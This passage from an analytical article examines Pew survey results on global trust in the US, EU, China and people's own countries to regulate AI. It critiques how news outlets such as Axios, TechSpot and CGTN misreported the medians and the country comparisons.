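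Most of China's apparent 16-point rise in a year, from 27% in 2025 to 43%, comes from comparing different kinds of countries. In the nine middle-income countries of the 2025 survey, the median for China was already 39%, only four points lower. The median for the United States is 35%, 15 points lower than in those nine countries in 2025, and the EU's is eight points lower. These differences are larger, but they are also unreliable as measures of change because the two groups don't contain the same countries.

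None of the five places where China leads was in the 2025 survey, so they have no earlier figures for comparison. There may be no country with trust figures for both years. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) gives the number of countries and regions asked as 12, and exactly 12 of the 37 places in the 2026 survey were new. These may not be the same 12, though, because ten of the new places are middle-income (all except Chile and Singapore), which does not fit well with a median based on seven.

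The newcomers also think unusually well of China. In Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026), 90% of Pakistanis had a favourable view of it, as did 75% of Malaysians, 72% of Sri Lankans, 57% of people in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and 56% of Bangladeshis. The same figures show how much a change of countries can do by itself:

- median favourable view of China in the 25 countries from the 2025 AI report: 44%
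- median in the 12 new places: 63.5%
- median in all 37: 51%

All three come from 2026 interviews. Adding the new places raises the median by seven points with no one changing their mind.

Opinion itself also shifted. Miner (2026) reported in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* that views of China had recently improved while views of the United States had worsened. By 2026, people still saw the United States more positively than China in only six countries, according to CNA's *China and Xi are seen more favourably than the US and Trump* (2026). Pew's Moira Fagan told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year. The News International called this a likely cause of the results on AI.

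That is plausible, given how closely trust followed general opinion in 2025, but the effect may be modest. In Turkey, 43% had a favourable view of China in 2026. Suppose they trusted it on AI at the 2025 rate for people with a favourable view, and everyone else at the rate for people with an unfavourable one. Trust in China would then be

0.43 × 55% + 0.57 × 21% ≈ 36%,

four points above the actual 32% of 2025. This assumes that people who come to like China also come to trust it on AI as much as its existing admirers do, which may not be true.

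China fares less well in a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most people now saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, but that China still trailed on trust. The poll was about the two countries' AI, not regulation, so it does not contradict Pew's result. A person in Malaysia could trust Beijing to keep AI companies under control and still prefer an American chatbot.

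## How the findings were reported and used

Pew published the 25-country report on October 15, 2025, and news sites covered it within days. They copied most of the figures correctly, and their mistakes were mainly in the headlines and in the wording around the numbers. Readers can check the coverage against the topline, Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025).

### Ranking Americans first

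*Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, published by the US news site Axios, ranked Americans as the most anxious about AI. The day after Pew's release, the technology site eWeek published *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025), which had almost the same headline and referred to Axios. TechSpot staff writer midian182 made the same claim in *The US is the country most worried about AI, Pew survey finds*.

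Italy tied with the United States at 50%, and Australia and Brazil were too close behind to rank below them. "The world" meant the 25 countries surveyed, which did not include China. All three articles qualified their headlines further down. Axios noted that Italy matched the American figure, midian182 named both countries as the most worried, and Jungco wrote that concern was similar in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. An accurate headline would have been "Americans are among the people most worried about AI, along with Italians and Australians." Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) had already used similar wording, placing "roughly half" of adults in five countries in the concerned group without ranking the countries.

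Axios also wrongly reported that Pew had interviewed 28,333 adults by phone in 25 countries outside the United States. The survey covered 24 such countries, and not all the interviews were by phone. Pew interviewed people online in Australia and face to face in ten countries, including India and Kenya, so people there without a phone could take part.

TechSpot made a smaller error, putting the share of people who were equally concerned and excited at 43% instead of 42%. This was probably a slip, since TechSpot also described the figure as "8% more" than 34%. It should have written "eight percentage points more", because 42 is about 24% more than 34.

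### Medians reported as shares of people

Axios wrote that "48% of people" had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI, and that 60% had little or no trust in China to do so. Jungco correctly described the figures on concern as medians but gave these two as shares of "respondents". Both figures are medians across countries, so an accurate sentence would be "In the median country, 48% of adults had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI."

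The difference is large because the survey includes India. India has about 1.45 billion of the roughly 3.57 billion people in the 25 countries, or 41%, and Indians trust the United States far more than most publics do. Multiplying each country's percentage by its approximate population, adding up the results and dividing by 3.57 billion gives these estimates:

| Answer | Median of 25 countries | Weighted by population |
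|---|---|---|
| Trust the United States | 37% | 52% |
| Distrust the United States | 48% | 32% |
| Trust the EU | 53% | 47% |

These estimates are rough, since the survey covers only adults and the weights use whole populations. Still, they reverse the order of the EU and the United States, but only because of India. Without India, the EU would lead by about 49% to 44%.

Like reporters, Poushter and colleagues blurred the distinction between the typical country and the total population. They explain the median in a box, but they also write that "more people globally tend to trust the EU" to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. That is true of the typical country in the survey but probably false of all the people who live in the 25 countries.

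Pew's own overview has a section headed "Trust in government to regulate AI", and this wording may also have encouraged reporters to write "government" where the question used "country", as TechSpot and the South African site IT-Online did. The change matters because Americans seem much less trusting when a question mentions the government.

### Reading feelings into the answers

Axios and Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, *International Polling Shows Fear of AI Across the World*, both left out the 42% who were equally concerned and excited. Without that figure, a reader might assume that everyone who is not mainly excited is afraid. One more clause would have prevented this, as in "In the median country, 34% are mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% feel both equally."

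Tangermann also wrote that much of the world was "growing deeply concerned", but one survey can't show that concern is growing, and Pew did not ask how deep it was. Tangermann treated having heard about AI as "AI literacy" and contrasted Pew's results with research that found less trust among people who are more AI literate. Pew measured only how much people said they had heard about AI, so the two findings may not conflict.

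Jungco made the opposite mistake with India and South Korea, where few people are mainly concerned, writing that people there "showed more optimism about AI's potential benefits". Pew did not ask about benefits. Indians were less likely than most to be mainly concerned about AI, but no more likely to be mainly excited, at 16%, the same as the median.

The claim is easier to defend for South Korea, where 22% were mainly excited, one of the highest shares in the survey. But 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited. The News International reported that in Pew's 2026 survey, roughly seven in ten or more South Koreans expected AI to cause job losses over the next two decades, about the same share as in the United States and Australia. People can evidently expect serious harm from AI without choosing "more concerned than excited".

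The 25-country survey did not ask why people felt as they did, but some reporters supplied a reason for the concern. Combs, in *AI anxiety*, an article for the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National*, ranked countries by concern about "labour disruption and other issues". In eWeek, Jungco headed a section "Job fears fuel American skepticism" and began it with a remark from Axios that unease about AI could upend workplaces. Axios had suggested a possible consequence of the concern, but Jungco made it part of an explanation for the concern. Jungco also cited a separate Pew study of job fears.

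Pew had linked internet use to how much people had heard about AI. Combs made a similar change to these findings, writing that Pew had linked internet use to how regularly people use AI.

Pew found that, within most countries, people excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In TechSpot's article, Midian182 described this as a pattern between countries, writing that more enthusiastic countries have more trust. That is only weakly true. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between the share of people who are mainly excited and the share who trust their own country is about 0.39, so differences in excitement would account for roughly 15% of the variation in trust. Canada has the smallest share of mainly excited people, 9%, yet 64% of Canadians trust their country. Sweden has a larger share of mainly excited people, 22%, but only 55% of Swedes trust their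 country.

A TechSpot reader objected to Pew's question in a comment on the article, arguing that being excited about AI is different from thinking it will be a good thing, and that a proper survey would ask about AI's effects on society. Pew's 2020 survey had included a question of that kind.

### Europe as the winner

*The National* led with the finding that people trusted the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI. Combs added in the second paragraph that people tended to trust their own countries most, which matches the medians. Whitford (2025) covered the survey for the regulatory news service MLex under the headline *EU leads in trust as regulator amid global AI concern, Pew says*. The headline overstated the result, because the median for people's own country was 55%, two points above the EU's. Whitford's opening paragraph correctly limited the comparison to the United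 States and China.

Pew's topline results show that more people trust the EU to regulate AI than trust either the US or China in 13 of the 25 countries surveyed. The EU is level with the US in Hungary and behind at least one of the two in the other 11 countries. Its leads in Greece and Japan are only one or two points. Among the nine middle-income countries, the EU ranks first only in Turkey. A more careful headline would be "In most richer countries, more people trust the EU than the US or China to regulate AI."

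Combs also suggested that China could look for support in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, and cited Pew's statement that people trust China more than the United States as if it covered all four. Pew's overview gives only Indonesia and South Africa as examples. In Kenya, 62% trust the United States and 61% trust China, and in Nigeria both figures are 79%. Mexico would have been a better example, since 24% there trust the United States and 38% trust China.

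The least accurate headline was Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*. In 16 of the 25 countries, most people trust their own country to regulate AI. Nigerians trust their own country less than the other three actors in the survey, but a majority trusts at least one of those three. That makes 17 countries where a majority trusts at least one of the four.

### The AI Index and policy

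The findings got a second round of coverage in 2026 through the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of data on AI, which includes a chapter on opinion surveys, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the 2026 Index included Pew's medians for trust in the EU, the United States and China. The article also cites Ipsos figures showing that, on average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, but only 31% did in the United States, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

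Combining the two surveys is useful but can easily mislead. The dev.ua article names Pew and its 25 countries but not Ipsos, so readers could think Pew found Americans to be the least trusting. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, and the share was lower in Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan. The article also describes two of the medians as shares of "respondents". ISCA, the professional body for accountants in Singapore, repeated all three medians but wrote that people trusted the EU to regulate AI "responsibly", which was the Ipsos wording. Pew had asked about regulating it "effectively".

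The Ipsos and Pew surveys agree closely on Indonesia, where 76% trusted their government in the Ipsos survey and 74% trusted their country in Pew's. They differ by 13 points on the United States. This fits the idea that asking about a government instead of a country matters less where people think well of their government, but the evidence is weak because Ipsos surveys people online and Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face.

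There is little sign so far that governments have used Pew's figures. Reporters have presented the figures alongside statements that officials made independently of the survey. Combs quoted Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, speaking at a think-tank event about China's efforts to build "reliant relationships" with other countries. The quotation does not mention the survey. The News International followed Pew's 2026 results with a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, supported slowing AI development.

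In the 2025 results, most people in five of the nine EU member states surveyed trusted the EU to regulate AI. European officials could fairly cite this as evidence of trust in the EU, but not of support for a particular law, since Pew did not ask about any.

### CGTN and the 2026 report

The headline of Pew's 37-country report was about jobs, and much of the coverage had the same focus, including Southern's article for *Search Engine Journal*. The News International covered both jobs and trust in China. It also included the middle answer on feelings about AI, reporting medians of 37% mainly concerned and 41% equally concerned and excited.

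On September 18, 2026, the day after Pew's release, China's state broadcaster, CGTN, ran a headline saying that China led the United States and the EU in trust to regulate AI "in Pew's latest survey". The headline alone suggests a result for the whole survey, which covered 37 places, but CGTN's summary specified that the result was "among 12 countries and regions". The summary also kept Pew's word "effectively", which The News International changed to "responsibly".

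Pew, rather than CGTN, probably chose the 12 places. The News International describes the seven middle-income countries behind its medians as those "surveyed on this question", which suggests that Pew asked the trust question in only some of the 37 places. If Pew asked it in 12 places and seven were middle-income, the other five were high-income. China did badly in high-income countries in 2025, so it could lead in the middle-income group without leading across all 12.

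The News International lists five places where people trust China more than either rival, which is fewer than half of the 12 if that list is complete. In the full 2025 table, China led both rivals in four of 25 countries: Indonesia, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico. Its leads in Argentina and Mexico were only three or four points.

CGTN's headline and the one in *The National* a year earlier both leave out that the result depends on which countries Pew counted, mostly rich ones in 2025 and middle-income ones in 2026. Someone who read only the headlines could conclude that the world had switched its trust from the EU to China within a year. CGTN could have avoided this by writing, "Across seven middle-income countries, median trust to regulate AI is higher for China than for the US or the EU."
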